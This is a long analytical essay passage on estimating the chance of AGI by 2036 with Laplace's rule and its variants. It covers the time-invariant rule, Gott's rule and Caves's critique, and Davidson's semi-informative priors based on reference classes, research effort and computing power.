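Sevilla and Erdil (2022) address the problem of the unit in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* with the example of two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquake for a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 1/3 chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 10/21, or 48%. The choice of unit matters more here than in the 2036 question because the record is only as long as the forecast period.

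Their solution is to treat time as continuous instead of counting trials. They assume a Poisson process, in which events occur at random at a constant average rate λ, measured for example in events per year. The chance of no event in a period of length t is then e^(−λt). The forecaster doesn't know λ, so they need a prior over it.

Sevilla and Erdil look for a prior f(λ) that stays the same when the unit of time changes. Switching units multiplies every rate by a constant c, so the density has to satisfy c × f(cλ) = f(λ) for all c and λ. This holds only if f(λ) is proportional to 1/λ, which is Jeffreys' prior for positive quantities. This prior is uniform in log λ, and it is improper unless end-points are set for λ.

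Suppose that S events have occurred in a time T. The likelihood is proportional to λ^S × e^(−λT), and multiplying it by the prior gives a posterior proportional to λ^(S−1) × e^(−λT). Averaging e^(−λt) over this posterior gives the chance of no event in a further time t:

(1 + t/T)^(−S)

With S = 0, the formula gives exactly 1 for any t, so after 70 years without AGI it would be certain that AGI will never come. As with Haldane's prior, the posterior is improper when every trial has failed.

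Sevilla and Erdil therefore add a virtual success, which changes the exponent from 0 to −1 and makes the chance of no event 1/(1 + t/T). For the 2036 question, T is 70 and t is 10, so the chance of no AGI is 1/(1 + 10/70) = 7/8 and the chance of AGI is 12.5%.

They give two arguments for the extra success. First, the ordinary Laplace rule approaches the same formula as trials become shorter, as the figures for monthly and daily trials suggest. Second, they use a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that gives more weight to patterns that shorter computer programs can produce. They consider only programs that output k zeros and then ones forever, and weight each by about 1/k². After a long run of zeros, this leads to the same formula. Both arguments assume that success comes eventually. They note that without this assumption, Solomonoff induction would put more and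 more weight on the program that outputs zeros forever.

The virtual success affects the answer more than the requirement about units. Adding it is equivalent to multiplying the 1/λ prior by λ, which gives a uniform prior over the rate. Half a virtual success would give an exponent of −1/2 and a 6.5% chance of AGI by 2036, while two would give a 23.4% chance. These formulas are also independent of the unit of time, so a forecaster who wants that property still has to choose the number of virtual successes on other grounds.

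Like the original rule, the continuous version gives AGI a high probability early in the research. After one year without AGI, it gives a 10/11 chance of AGI in the next ten years, and after one month a chance of more than 99%. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using it when the forecast covers a much longer period than the record. They also acknowledge that the virtual success makes low rates artificially unlikely, so the formula is unreliable when there is good reason to expect a long wait. For such cases they recommend a prior informed by background knowledge, like Davidson's.

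### Gott's rule and the Pareto distribution

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott III had published the same formula in 1993, with a different justification. As Caves (2008) explains in *Predicting future duration from present age*, Gott assumed that nobody observes a phenomenon at a special moment in its life, so an observer is equally likely to be at any point between its beginning and its end. There is a 50% chance that the observer is in the first half, with at least as much time ahead as has already passed. More generally, the chance that the phenomenon lasts at least another Y times its present age is 1/(1+Y).

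For a 70-year stretch of AI research without AGI, another ten years corresponds to Y = 1/7, and the chance that the stretch lasts at least ten more years is 7/8. Gott usually reported a 95% interval for the remaining duration, from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it. For AGI, this interval runs from late 2028 to 4756.

Caves, a physicist, accepts Gott's reasoning for a phenomenon whose age the observer doesn't know, but Gott applies the rule to things whose age he knows, such as the Berlin Wall or the human species. Learning the age rules out every total duration shorter than that age and otherwise leaves the forecaster's prior over durations unchanged. Gott's argument contains no such prior, so it can't produce a forecast from a known age.

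Gott also endorsed a Bayesian derivation, which Caves rejects as well. It starts from a prior density proportional to 1/D, where D is the total duration. Given D, it treats every present age from 0 to D as equally likely, which gives a second factor of 1/D. The posterior is then proportional to 1/D² for durations longer than the present age, and Gott's rule follows. The derivation overlooks the fact that a person who comes across something in progress at a random time is more likely to find a long-lasting thing than a short-lived one. The prior therefore needs an extra factor of D, which cancels the second 1/D. A forecaster who wants Gott's rule has to start from a 1/D² prior instead.

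This is almost the same prior over waiting times that Laplace's rule uses, since 1/(n(n+1)) is nearly 1/n² for large n. Caves thinks Gott's rule is the best choice when the forecaster can't identify any relevant time scale, and a bad one otherwise. The same condition therefore applies to Laplace's rule.

To make the point, Caves compiled a list in 1999 of 24 dogs whose owners worked or studied in his department. By Gott's rule, each dog had a 50% chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six dogs over ten years old, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live that long. Gott declined, saying that his rule applied to a dog picked at random from the list. By 2008 all six had died without reaching twice their 1999 ages.

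Other ambitious technologies took some time to develop, and computing power has grown at a measurable rate. Anyone who thinks either fact is evidence about when AGI will arrive has a time scale, though a less well established one than the lifespan of a dog. By Caves's standard, they should build it into the prior even if doing so is difficult.

Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, argued for the Pareto distribution, under which a wait that has already lasted x years has a (x/y)^α chance of lasting more than y years in total. With α = 1 this is the time-invariant rule, and α plays the same role as the number of virtual successes. They argued from dimensional analysis that only ratios of times can matter if there is no natural time scale. They also derived the distribution from Laplace's rule with a constant but unknown rate, and drew on stable distributions, whose shape stays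 the same when independent draws are added together.

Davidson describes their work as a distribution over the arrival of AGI, but they forecast an earlier event. According to *New Paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, they were predicting when it will become clear how much progress remains before AGI. They compare this moment to a plane starting to taxi to the runway, with take-off still to come. If that moment does come before AGI, their distribution would give dates that are too early for AGI itself.

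MIRI reports the conclusion that a Pareto distribution gives more reason to prepare for the near term than a less skewed distribution with the same median. For example, the time-invariant rule has a median wait of another 70 years but still gives a 12.5% probability that transformative AI will arrive in the next ten years, by 2036. A normal distribution with the same median and a standard deviation of 25 years gives a probability of less than 1%.

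### Where the count starts

The answer to the 2036 question depends heavily on when the count starts but barely on the unit of time. When Davidson tested Laplace's rule with different starting points, his 20% fell to 7% for a count from 1800, around the industrial revolution, and rose to 43% for a count from 2000, about when the computing power needed to run a human brain first became affordable. The same starting points give 4.2% and 27% for the 2036 question.

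William MacAskill and Toby Ord faced this problem when they debated whether the present is the most influential time in history. MacAskill preferred a uniform prior over everyone who will ever live. If there are 100 billion people in total, each has a one-in-a-million chance of being among the 100,000 most influential. Ord argued that the prior should favour earlier times, because human extinction or a permanent lock-in of one set of values would prevent any later century from being decisive. He suggested 1/n², in line with Laplace's rule, as an illustration.

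MacAskill objected that Laplace's rule gives very different probabilities for the same event depending on when one begins to count. With one trial per century, the rule puts the chance of a lock-in this century at 1/4 if one counts from the industrial revolution (two full centuries), about 2% from the first civilisations (some 50 centuries), and 0.05% from the origin of *Homo sapiens* (about 2,000 centuries). The probability given by a uniform prior also depends on the group one considers, but there the event changes with the group. Being the funniest person in Scotland is a different achievement from being the funniest person in Britain, so the two should have different probabilities.

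He also objected that the rule's probabilities needn't add up to one. If exactly three people will ever live, one of them must be the most influential, yet the rule gives the three a combined chance of only 3/4. Ord replied that he wouldn't use the rule when the total population is fixed, only when the total is radically unknown or when the event, if it happens, rules out later times. Ord thought the uniform prior had a worse defect, because it implies almost no chance of extinction or lock-in in the next century before anyone has looked at the evidence.

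The first arrival of AGI resembles the cases for which Ord reserved the rule, since success ends the series and nobody knows how long the series will be. MacAskill's complaint about the sum is therefore a weak objection to a forecast of AGI, but his objection about the starting point fully applies. In reply to a related worry about which period should get the initial 50%, Ord suggested choosing the period over which one would have given the event an even chance before any failures, and using Laplace's rule only to update from there. Davidson's first-trial probability serves the same purpose, because with one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 means an even chance within 299 years. With that prior, counting from 2000 instead of 1956 raises the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 only from 2.6% to 3.0%.

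## Setting the prior from the history of other technologies

Davidson replaces Laplace's even chance of AGI in the first year of research with a probability based on how long other ambitious projects took. He calls this a semi-informative prior because it draws on general knowledge about research and technology but ignores how AI systems work and what they can do. With his central inputs and yearly trials, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 2.6%, compared with 12.3% under Laplace's rule.

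### Four inputs and their formulas

The forecaster chooses four inputs:

- The first-trial probability, 1/N, expresses how hard AGI seemed before anyone tried to build it.
- The number of virtual successes, v, controls how quickly failures lower the estimate.
- The start date is when failures begin to count. Failure to build AGI before that date should reveal very little about the chance of success after it.
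- The definition of a trial can be a calendar year, as in Davidson's basic version, or an amount of research or computing power.

Laplace's rule is the special case with N = 2, v = 1, a start in 1956 and yearly trials.

In the beta distribution, v is the first parameter. The mean has to equal 1/N, so the two parameters add up to vN, and n failures raise that total to vN + n. The expected chance that the next trial succeeds is therefore

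v/(vN + n) = 1/(N + n/v)

In the denominator on the right, N is the difficulty the forecaster expected at the outset, and n/v is the amount the failures have added to it. With N = 300 and v = 1, for example, 70 failures lower the estimate from 1/300 to 1/370.

To keep these two effects separate, Davidson sets the strength of the prior through v rather than through the total number of imagined trials. If a forecaster fixed the total at 20, ten years of failure would lower an estimate of 1/2 only to 1/3, but would lower an estimate of 1/500 to 1/750, which is too large a change for someone who expected to wait centuries.

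The formulas are simpler with one virtual success, which he uses for most of his results. After i failures, the chance that the next trial also fails is (N−1+i)/(N+i). To get the chance of n failures in a row, we multiply these fractions for every i from 0 to n−1. Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves

(N−1)/(N−1+n)

As with Laplace's rule, dividing the chance of n+m failures by the chance of n failures and subtracting the result from one gives the chance of AGI within the next m trials:

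m/(N+n+m−1)

For the 2036 question, n is 70 and m is 10, so the answer is 10/(N+79). Davidson counts to the end of 2020, which gives 16/(N+79). Moving the start of the forecast from 2020 to 2026 therefore reduces each of his results for this version to five-eighths of its value, for any N.

A forecaster can also choose N so that the length of a trial doesn't affect the forecast. Suppose someone thinks AGI had a 25% chance of arriving in the first century of research. This belief requires N = 301 with yearly trials and N = 3,601 with monthly trials. The answer to the 2036 question is then 10/380 with yearly trials and 120/4,560 with monthly trials, both of which are 2.6%. The objection that research doesn't come in discrete trials therefore has little force against the length of a trial, but it has more against the choice to count calendar time, because counting research effort or computing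 power instead can change the answer a good deal.

### Four reference classes

To choose N, Davidson looks for groups of past cases that resemble AGI, estimates a suitable first-trial probability for each group, and weighs the results by how relevant he considers each group. He picked four groups because he could get usable numbers from them, and he does not claim that they are the closest matches to AGI. He calls all the resulting arguments "fairly weak".

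He gives most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. AGI fits this description, since well-funded organisations are pursuing it and most relevant experts think it possible in principle. He lists 11 past successes from fields such as physics, medicine and transport, with a median completion time of 75 years, and derives three values:

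- A lower bound of 1/3000. Anything lower would give a serious field less than about a 3% chance of achieving a central aim in a century.
- A conservative estimate of 1/300, which implies a 25% chance within a century.
- An optimistic estimate of 1/50, which implies a 50% chance within 50 years.

If we took the median of 75 years at face value, the first-trial probability would be 1/76 and the probability of AGI by 2036 would be 6.5%. Davidson's conservative estimate is much lower because the list contains only successes and because AGI may be unusually ambitious. Both are good reasons, but he has no count of the projects that failed, so the size of the correction is his judgement. In Open Philanthropy's blog post accompanying the report, he sets a higher minimum, a 5% chance in the first 50 years. That implies a first-trial probability of about 1/950, three times his lower bound.

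The number of ambitious projects under way at once limits how high the first-trial probability can be. If AGI has a reasonable chance of arriving each year because a research field is pursuing it, other technologies that fields are pursuing should too. Setting that chance too high would predict more breakthroughs than the world produces. Davidson assumes that scientific fields were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020. He expects fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in ten years, and derives a first-trial probability below 1/100. Expecting fewer than 0.25 lowers the limit to 1/300.

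These numbers are consistent if each field has already failed for about a century. By then an estimated yearly chance of 1/100 has fallen to 1/200, and ten technologies with that chance produce about 0.5 successes per decade. He considers the check highly relevant in principle, because a method that makes unrealistic predictions about other technologies shouldn't be trusted on AGI, but he gives very little weight to the exact limits, which rest on several doubtful assumptions.

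Another upper limit comes from how often technologies have transformed work and society, since AGI can't be more likely than a transformative technology of any kind. Open Philanthropy's post names two candidates, the Neolithic Revolution and the Industrial Revolution. Two events in 10,000 years would suggest a yearly chance of 1/5000. But technology now advances much faster than it did in ancient times, so Davidson assumes that the chance of a transformation in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. This raises the chance for recent years and gives him an upper limit of 1/130 a year for AGI.

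The assumption about progress matters more here than the two historical events. A first-trial probability of 1/5000 gives 0.2% for the 2036 question, while 1/130 gives 4.8%. He finds this class somewhat informative, partly because it quantifies the common objection that AGI would change the world too much to be realistic. Its main weakness is that there are very few comparable events, and possibly none.

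The best data concern notable mathematical conjectures. AI Impacts, a research group, studied how long such conjectures stay open, using a set not selected for difficulty. It found that an unsolved conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year. The comparison makes sense if AGI depends on one deep insight. Davidson doubts that it does and considers this class the least informative of the four. The 1/170 may also be an average over conjectures that had already been open for decades. If so, it already reflects their failures, and a forecaster who uses it as a first-trial probability and then lowers it for 70 failed years counts failure twice.

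| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036, after 70 failures | Davidson's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies a scientific field is trying to build | above 1/3000; estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | above 0.3%; 2.6% and 7.8% | most informative |
| Number of such projects under way | below 1/100, or below 1/300 | below 5.6%, or below 2.6% | weakly informative |
| Transformative technologies | below 1/130 | below 4.8% | somewhat informative |
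| Mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | about 4.0% | least informative |

He combines the four informally and favours a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a best guess of 1/300, "perhaps higher". Epoch AI's explainer gives this best guess as 4%, but that figure is the chance of AGI by 2036 that follows from it. He adds that others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction.

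Apart from the conjectures, to which he gives little weight, only the class of technologies that a field is trying to build gives a reason not to go below this range. Someone who doubts that AGI belongs with powered flight and other eventual successes can therefore accept the rest of the argument and still conclude that the chance of AGI by 2036 is a small fraction of 1%.

### How much each input matters

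With yearly trials from 1956 and one virtual success, Davidson found an 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036 for a first-trial probability of 1/100, 4.2% for 1/300 and 1.5% for 1/1000. The corresponding answers to the 2036 question are 5.6%, 2.6% and 0.9%. The choice of first-trial probability within his preferred range therefore changes the forecast by a factor of about six.

The number of virtual successes and the start date usually matter less. The table gives the answer to the 2036 question when one of them changes and everything else stays the same.

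| Version | First-trial probability 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One virtual success, count from 1956 | 5.6% | 2.6% | 0.93% |
| A tenth of a virtual success | 1.2% | 0.95% | 0.57% |
| Half a virtual success | 3.9% | 2.2% | 0.87% |
| Two virtual successes | 7.1% | 2.9% | 0.96% |
| Ten virtual successes | 8.9% | 3.2% | 0.99% |
| Count from 2000 | 7.4% | 3.0% | 0.97% |
| Count from 1650 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 0.72% |
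| Count from 5000 BC, all years equal | 0.14% | 0.14% | 0.12% |
| Count from 5000 BC, with less weight on years of slow progress | 3.1% | 1.9% | 0.82% |

Davidson prefers between half and one virtual success. Over that range, his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 varies from 6.4% to 8.9% if the first-trial probability is 1/100, and from 3.6% to 4.2% if it is 1/300. These ranges overstate the effect of this choice, because a forecaster who assumes fewer virtual successes would probably raise the first-trial probability to compensate. For example, an even chance of AGI in the first century requires a first-trial probability of about 1/100 with one virtual success and about 1/50 with half of one. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 8.9% in the first case and 8.0% in the second.

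He chose the range by asking which updates seem reasonable. Suppose someone starts with a yearly chance of 1/100 and sees 50 years of failure. With a tenth of a virtual success, the estimate falls to 1/600. He finds this drop far too large, since 50 failures in a row aren't very surprising at that rate. With ten virtual successes, even 100 years of failure lower the estimate only to 1/110. He considers this drop too small, because 100 failures in a row would have a probability of only about 37% if the yearly chance really were 1/100.

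The reference classes favour a low v, because AGI loosely resembles several of them and their members vary widely in difficulty. A high v would be appropriate if AGI clearly belonged to one class whose members were all about equally difficult, since we would then know its difficulty fairly precisely.

One possible start date is 1650, roughly when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. Another is 5000 BC, which reflects the view that people have always tried to automate their work. Counting every year since 5000 BC equally would reduce the chance of AGI by 2036 to almost nothing, but it assumes that a year in the Bronze Age offered as good a chance of building AGI as a year today.

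Davidson therefore gives less weight to years with less progress, using three measures. The period from 5000 BC to 1956 then counts as 168 modern years if he weights by world population, 220 if he weights by economic growth, and 139 if he weights by technological progress in France. He chose France because it has good data and was near the technological frontier in both Roman and modern times. With one virtual success, 139 extra failures have the same effect as adding 139 to N. Someone who started at 1/100 in 5000 BC would have reached 1/239 by 1956, which is still within his preferred range.

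### Why 70 years of failure change a cautious forecast so little

Evidence changes a forecaster's belief less the more the forecaster expected it. A forecaster who starts with a 1/1000 chance of success per year assigns a 93% probability to 70 years of failure, so seeing those failures should change the forecast very little.

| First-trial probability | Chance of 70 failures in a row | Chance of AGI in the first ten years | Chance of AGI in the ten years to 2036 |
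|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 91% | 12.3% |
| 1/100 | 59% | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 81% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 93% | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Under Laplace's rule, the failures have cut the ten-year chance to about a seventh of what it was. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, they have cut it by less than a fifth, and with 1/1000 they have barely changed it. The start date and v hardly matter at low first-trial probabilities because both work by changing the size of the update on failure, which is small at those probabilities.

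People who say AGI is unlikely soon because decades of research haven't produced it are often relying on a different belief, that AGI was always going to take centuries. According to Open Philanthropy's post, the record to 2020 tends to rule out a chance above 15% by 2036 in Davidson's framework, but it doesn't justify a chance below 5%. With one virtual success and a count from 1956, the chance by 2036 is 10/(N+79), which stays below 12.5% however easy someone thought AGI would be.

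The lower limit depends on v. With v at 0.1 virtual successes, a forecaster who started at 1/100 now gives AGI a 1.2% chance by the end of 2036, and the failures account for most of the drop. Davidson accepts that such a large update could be reasonable for someone who knew in 1956 that AGI would be either very easy or very hard, because decades of failure would then be strong evidence that it is very hard. He sees no evidence for that view in the information his framework uses. A sceptic who relies on the record of failure has to argue that AGI had to be either very easy or very hard, and few do so explicitly.

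### The assumption of a constant yearly chance

Giving every year of research the same chance of success is plainly unrealistic. Researchers in 1957 hadn't had time to complete the necessary steps, so AGI was more likely in 1970 than in 1957, but the model makes it most likely in the first year. Davidson accepts the criticism and gives three replies.

One option is to start the count later. If AI research had no chance of success in its first ten years, the forecaster can begin in 1966. He doesn't find this fully satisfying, since the real chance would have risen gradually rather than jumping from zero in a single year.

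A better reply is to change the model. In his conjunctive version, AGI requires several separate achievements, such as human-level vision and human-level planning, and each has its own semi-informative prior. Suppose there are two, each with a first-trial probability of 1/100. The chance that any one of them is complete after t years is t/(t+99), and the chance that both are complete is the square of this. After 100 years this comes to 25%, the same as in the ordinary model with 1/300. The chance that both are complete is 17.2% after 70 years and 20.0% after 80. Given that AGI hasn't arrived in 70 years, the chance that it arrives in the next ten is therefore

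(0.200 − 0.172) / (1 − 0.172) = 3.4%

The ordinary model gives 2.6%. The more realistic model gives a higher forecast because it keeps the total probability for the first century the same but shifts some of it from the early years to later ones. With 100 separate achievements, Davidson's own figure for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 6.9%.

He also simulated a sequential version, in which each step has to follow the one before. With ten steps, the yearly chance stays low for longer and overtakes that of the ordinary model after about 50 years. From then on, the two differ by at most a factor of about two.

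This agreement depends on not knowing how many steps remain. The models assume only that at least one is incomplete, so after several decades they still give some weight to AGI being a single step away. The probability of AGI by 2036 would be much lower if a forecaster knew that two or more independent steps remained. Applying Laplace's rule to each step gives 12.3% if one remains, 1.5% if two remain and 0.2% if three remain.

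Those low figures are based on an extreme form of independence, in which a forecaster who had seen 997 of 1,000 achievements completed would be no more optimistic about the last three. But the figures show how much a forecast depends on information that Davidson deliberately leaves out.

One academic reviewer of Davidson's report still thought it paid too little attention to change over time. In the reviewer's view, if AGI needs three breakthroughs, the forecaster should recalculate the inputs after each one. The chance of success would also change if governments turned against AI research, or if one country attacked another to stop it from building AGI first. The reviewer suspected that ten clever people could list many more such factors. Davidson agreed that his report probably misses some considerations that nobody has thought of, and said readers should treat it as one perspective on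 the question.

His third reply is that a forecaster can adopt the beta-geometric distribution over arrival years directly, so the assumption of a constant chance doesn't need to be true. With one virtual success, this distribution gives year n a probability of (N−1)/((N+n−2)(N+n−1)). He argues that other reasonable distributions, based on the same view of how hard AGI is and how much failures should count, would change the result by less than a factor of two.

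To test this, he compares his curve with two that decline more slowly. One assumes the yearly chance is known exactly, so failures don't change it, and the other spreads probability evenly over the years. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, his curve gives 4.2% by 2036, and he reports 5.2% and 5.3% for the alternatives. With 1/100, the three figures are 8.9%, 15% and 16%.

But his figures for the even spread are the shares of probability it gives to the years 2021 to 2036 before any failures. After 64 failures, those 16 years make up a larger share of the remaining probability. The correct figures are 6.8% (16/236) at 1/300 and 44% (16/36) at 1/100. In the 2036 question, the even spread gives 4.3% and 33%, while his curve gives 2.6% and 5.6%.

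So the claim that the shape of the curve hardly matters holds at 1/300 a year but not at 1/100. Davidson could reply with his objection to arbitrary end-points, since an even spread at 1/100 a year makes AGI certain by the end of 2056. That is a fair defence, but it makes his result depend on rejecting end-points as well as on the four inputs.

### Judgement in the choice of cases

The other main criticism concerns the reference classes. Epoch AI considers them, along with the adjustments for research effort and computing power, the most important part of the framework, and points out that different classes would lead to very different conclusions. Davidson's reviewers suggested several alternatives, including difficult business problems, the time between the first idea for a technology and its realisation, and ancient, extremely hard ambitions such as immortality, teleportation, turning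 lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. People have achieved only the last of those four ambitions, and it took thousands of years. A forecaster who put AGI in that group would choose a first-trial probability far below 1/1000.

A related worry is that the method could make almost any wild prediction look plausible. If it gives AGI a few per cent chance by 2036, it might do the same for the philosopher's stone. Davidson replies that the inputs would differ, because no serious scientific field is looking for the philosopher's stone, people sought it for centuries without success, and experts regard it as impossible, while the human brain proves that general intelligence can exist. This answers the worry, but it also confirms that the result comes from the forecaster's choice of inputs. Davidson also concedes that his judgements might not change if AGI were defined as something slightly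 easier or harder to achieve, although the true probability would change.

Economist Robin Hanson's *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) contrasts two kinds of mathematical paper. The ideal kind makes its assumptions clear in the abstract and introduction, so a reader who trusts the authors to avoid mistakes can skip the rest, whereas the other kind makes readers search for key assumptions throughout the text. The distinction matters for a semi-informative prior because the formulas are simple and hardly anyone disputes them, so a reader deciding whether to believe the 2.6% has to examine the 11 successful technologies, the ten current projects and the two historical revolutions.

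The reviewer who raised the problem of change over time also objected to summarising so much uncertainty in a single probability. A coin we know to be fair and a coin we know nothing about both get a probability of one half for heads, yet a cautious person might bet differently on them. The reviewer called the estimate probably as reasonable as any other single number, but wouldn't bet money on it. The reviewer recommended keeping a set of weighted priors and choosing the action that minimises regret.

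In his reply, Davidson gave an example in which one of five equally weighted models predicts that AGI is near and the other four predict that it is far away. Preparing for AGI is worth 3 if it is near and 0 if it is far, and not preparing is worth 1 either way. The expected value of preparing is 0.6, so someone who maximises expected value doesn't prepare. But the largest possible regret is 1 from preparing and 2 from not preparing, so someone who wants to minimise their worst regret does prepare. Davidson thought the idea worth pursuing, but said it would require a much larger project that compared the value of possible actions at different arrival dates.

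A critic later argued online that all three academic reviews were strongly negative, in the sense that anyone who agreed with them wouldn't use the report to make decisions. Davidson disagreed about two of them. He said that in the passages the critic quoted, the reviewers objected to the precision of the numbers and the use of a single probability, but didn't address whether the estimate was too high or too low. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a reader can regard 2.6% as a fair middle value and still think the evidence for it is too weak to support a major decision.

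Davidson has proposed testing the method by listing the developments that people in 1920 expected to be important in the 20th century, applying the framework to each, and checking how often its predictions came true. The list would include failures, which his 11 successful technologies leave out, so it could be used to measure the correction that he had to estimate by judgement.

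## Counting research effort and computing power instead of years

Counting each year as one trial treats 1960 and 2026 as equal opportunities to build AGI, even though few people worked on AI in 1960 and computers were much less powerful. Davidson therefore tries two other definitions of a trial: a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far, and a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop a single AI system. Both raise the forecast. With a yearly first-trial probability of 1/300, he estimates the chance of AGI by 2036, judged from the end of 2020, at about 4% using years and 8% using researcher-years. Using computing power, he gets about 10%, or 15% after adding estimates from biology and a later start date.

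### Why the steps are percentages

Computing work is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. If each trial were a fixed amount of work, such as 10²¹ FLOP, an increase from 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP would contain 900 trials, and an increase from 10²⁹ to 10³⁰ would contain 900 million. If each trial is instead a 1% increase in computation, every tenfold increase contains about 231 trials (ln 10 / ln 1.01). The percentage definition suits a forecaster who doesn't know whether AGI needs 10²⁵ FLOP or 10³⁵, and so has no reason to think later tenfold increases offer vastly more chances than earlier ones.

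Davidson also derives the percentage steps from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. If A is the level of AI technology and L the number of researchers, the model is

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

where δ is a constant and φ describes how past progress affects present work. A positive φ means that earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, and a negative φ means that ideas become harder to find. Moving the A terms to one side and adding up over time makes A^(1−φ) proportional to R, the total researcher-years so far, apart from a starting constant. A 1% increase in R then raises A by about 1/(1−φ) per cent, whether the field is small or large. With φ = −1, for example, the increase is half a per cent. So if every 1% improvement in the technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, every 1% increase in researcher-years does too.

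The derivation requires φ to be below 1, and there is decent evidence that it is. If φ were 1, technology would grow at a rate proportional to the number of researchers, but in the 20th century the number of researchers grew exponentially while the growth rate stayed roughly constant. The other assumption, that each 1% improvement has the same chance of producing AGI, is a judgement about what "level of technology" means, and Davidson acknowledges that it isn't trivial. For computing power he uses the same model, with growth in the largest training run in place of the number of researchers.

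### From years to researcher-years

The first-trial probability of 1/300 a year came from comparisons with other fields that didn't account for how fast those fields were growing. To convert it, Davidson assumes the yearly forecast would be reasonable for a field growing at 4.3% a year. That was the average growth in the effective number of American researchers between 1930 and 2014, according to the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. If AI research had grown at that rate, changing the unit from years to research effort shouldn't change the forecast.

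At 4.3% growth, one year contains ln 1.043 / ln 1.01 = 4.23 trials. The yearly version gives AGI an even chance of arriving within 299 years, which is 299 × 4.23 = 1,265 trials, so N is about 1,266.

AI research has probably grown faster than 4.3%. Davidson's sources suggested anything from 3% to 21% a year, and he settled on 11% because the *AI Index 2019* found that the number of peer-reviewed AI papers had grown by 11.4% a year over two decades. That gives 10.5 trials a year, so about 671 had failed by the end of 2020 and 168 were to come by 2036:

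168 / (1,265 + 671 + 168) = 8%

For the 2036 question, the same growth rate gives 734 failed trials by the end of 2026 and 105 trials still to come. The resulting probability is 5.0%, compared with 2.6% when each trial is a calendar year.

The number of trials per year is about 2.5 times what Davidson treats as typical, but the probability only doubles, because there have also been 2.5 times as many failures. If the field has always produced k trials a year and continues to, the probability of arrival by 2036 is 10k/(N−1+80k), which approaches but never exceeds 12.5% as k increases. However rapid growth has been since 1956, the forecast can therefore exceed the figure from the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule only if growth is faster in the future than it was in the past.

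The 4.3% growth rate is open to question. Davidson notes that a few large, slow-growing fields can dominate total American research, so its growth rate is not that of a typical field. Using 8.6% instead, which is near the top of the range for individual fields, lowers his probability of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 5.1%. The actual growth rate matters about as much. A rate of 3% a year gives a probability of 3.2%, and 21% gives 11%. The number of papers is also a loose measure of the number of researchers, because each researcher can publish more.

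### From researcher-years to computing power

The second conversion depends on a number Davidson calls X. One doubling of total researcher-years is as likely to produce AGI as X doublings of the computing power behind the largest AI system. A high X means extra computing power contributes little compared with extra research.

Davidson estimates X from an OpenAI analysis of ImageNet, a test of image recognition. Better algorithms had cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 5.5 halvings. At 11% annual growth, total researcher-years doubled about once in the same period. One doubling of research was therefore equivalent to about 5.5 doublings of computing power, and Davidson uses X = 5 as his central estimate. The evidence is thin because it comes from a single benchmark, and he thinks the estimate may be too low because researchers also contribute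 in ways other than improving efficiency.

With X = 5, the 1,265 trials become 6,325, so N is about 6,300. The number of failures depends on how much computing power has already increased. Davidson measures the increase from the amount of computing $1 would buy in 1956. By 2020 the price of computing had fallen by a factor of 10¹¹, and OpenAI had spent about $4.6 million on computing to train its language model GPT-3, the largest system at the time. Multiplying these gives an increase of between 17 and 18 orders of magnitude, or about 4,090 failed trials. The choice of $1 is arbitrary, but starting from $100 would raise his results by only about two percentage points.

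He assumes that the price will fall by another factor of 100 by 2036 and considers two levels of spending on the largest training run.

| | $100 million by 2036 | $100 billion by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in computing power over GPT-3 | about 2,200 times | about 2.2 million times |
| Trials between 2020 and 2036 | 770 | 1,470 |
| Total of N−1, failures and trials to come | 11,185 | 11,885 |
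| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 7% | 12% |

One table heading in Davidson's report also gives "$100 million" for the higher case, but his text and results show that he means $100 billion. He weights the two cases equally, which produces the 10%.

Counting computing power instead of years can raise the forecast much more than this for someone who doubted AGI from the start. A yearly first-trial probability of 1/3000 gives a 0.5% chance of AGI by 2036 if trials are years, but 8.1% with X = 1 and spending of $100 billion. However, X = 1 assumes that doubling the largest training run is worth as much as doubling all the research ever done on AI. With X = 5, the probability falls to 2.1%.

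Davidson also tries to set the first-trial probability directly from biology instead of years. One version gives AGI an even chance by the time the largest run reaches 10²⁴ FLOP, his estimate of the computation a human brain performs in its first 30 years. A second gives it an even chance by 10⁴¹ FLOP, Ajeya Cotra's estimate for the nervous systems of all animals over the course of evolution. This version rules out AGI below 10²¹ FLOP, the computation needed to run a brain-sized system for two weeks to find its faults. A third spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ FLOP. Averaged over the two spending levels, the three versions give 12%, about 18% and 22%. Davidson gets his 15% by weighting these results and the original 10% equally.

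The evolutionary version gives a higher probability than the one based on a human lifetime, even though it assumes that AGI needs far more computing power. It counts trials only from 10²¹ FLOP onward, so about 570 had failed by 2020 instead of 4,090, and fewer failures lower the probability less. A good part of the rise from 10% to 15% therefore comes from leaving out most of the failed trials.

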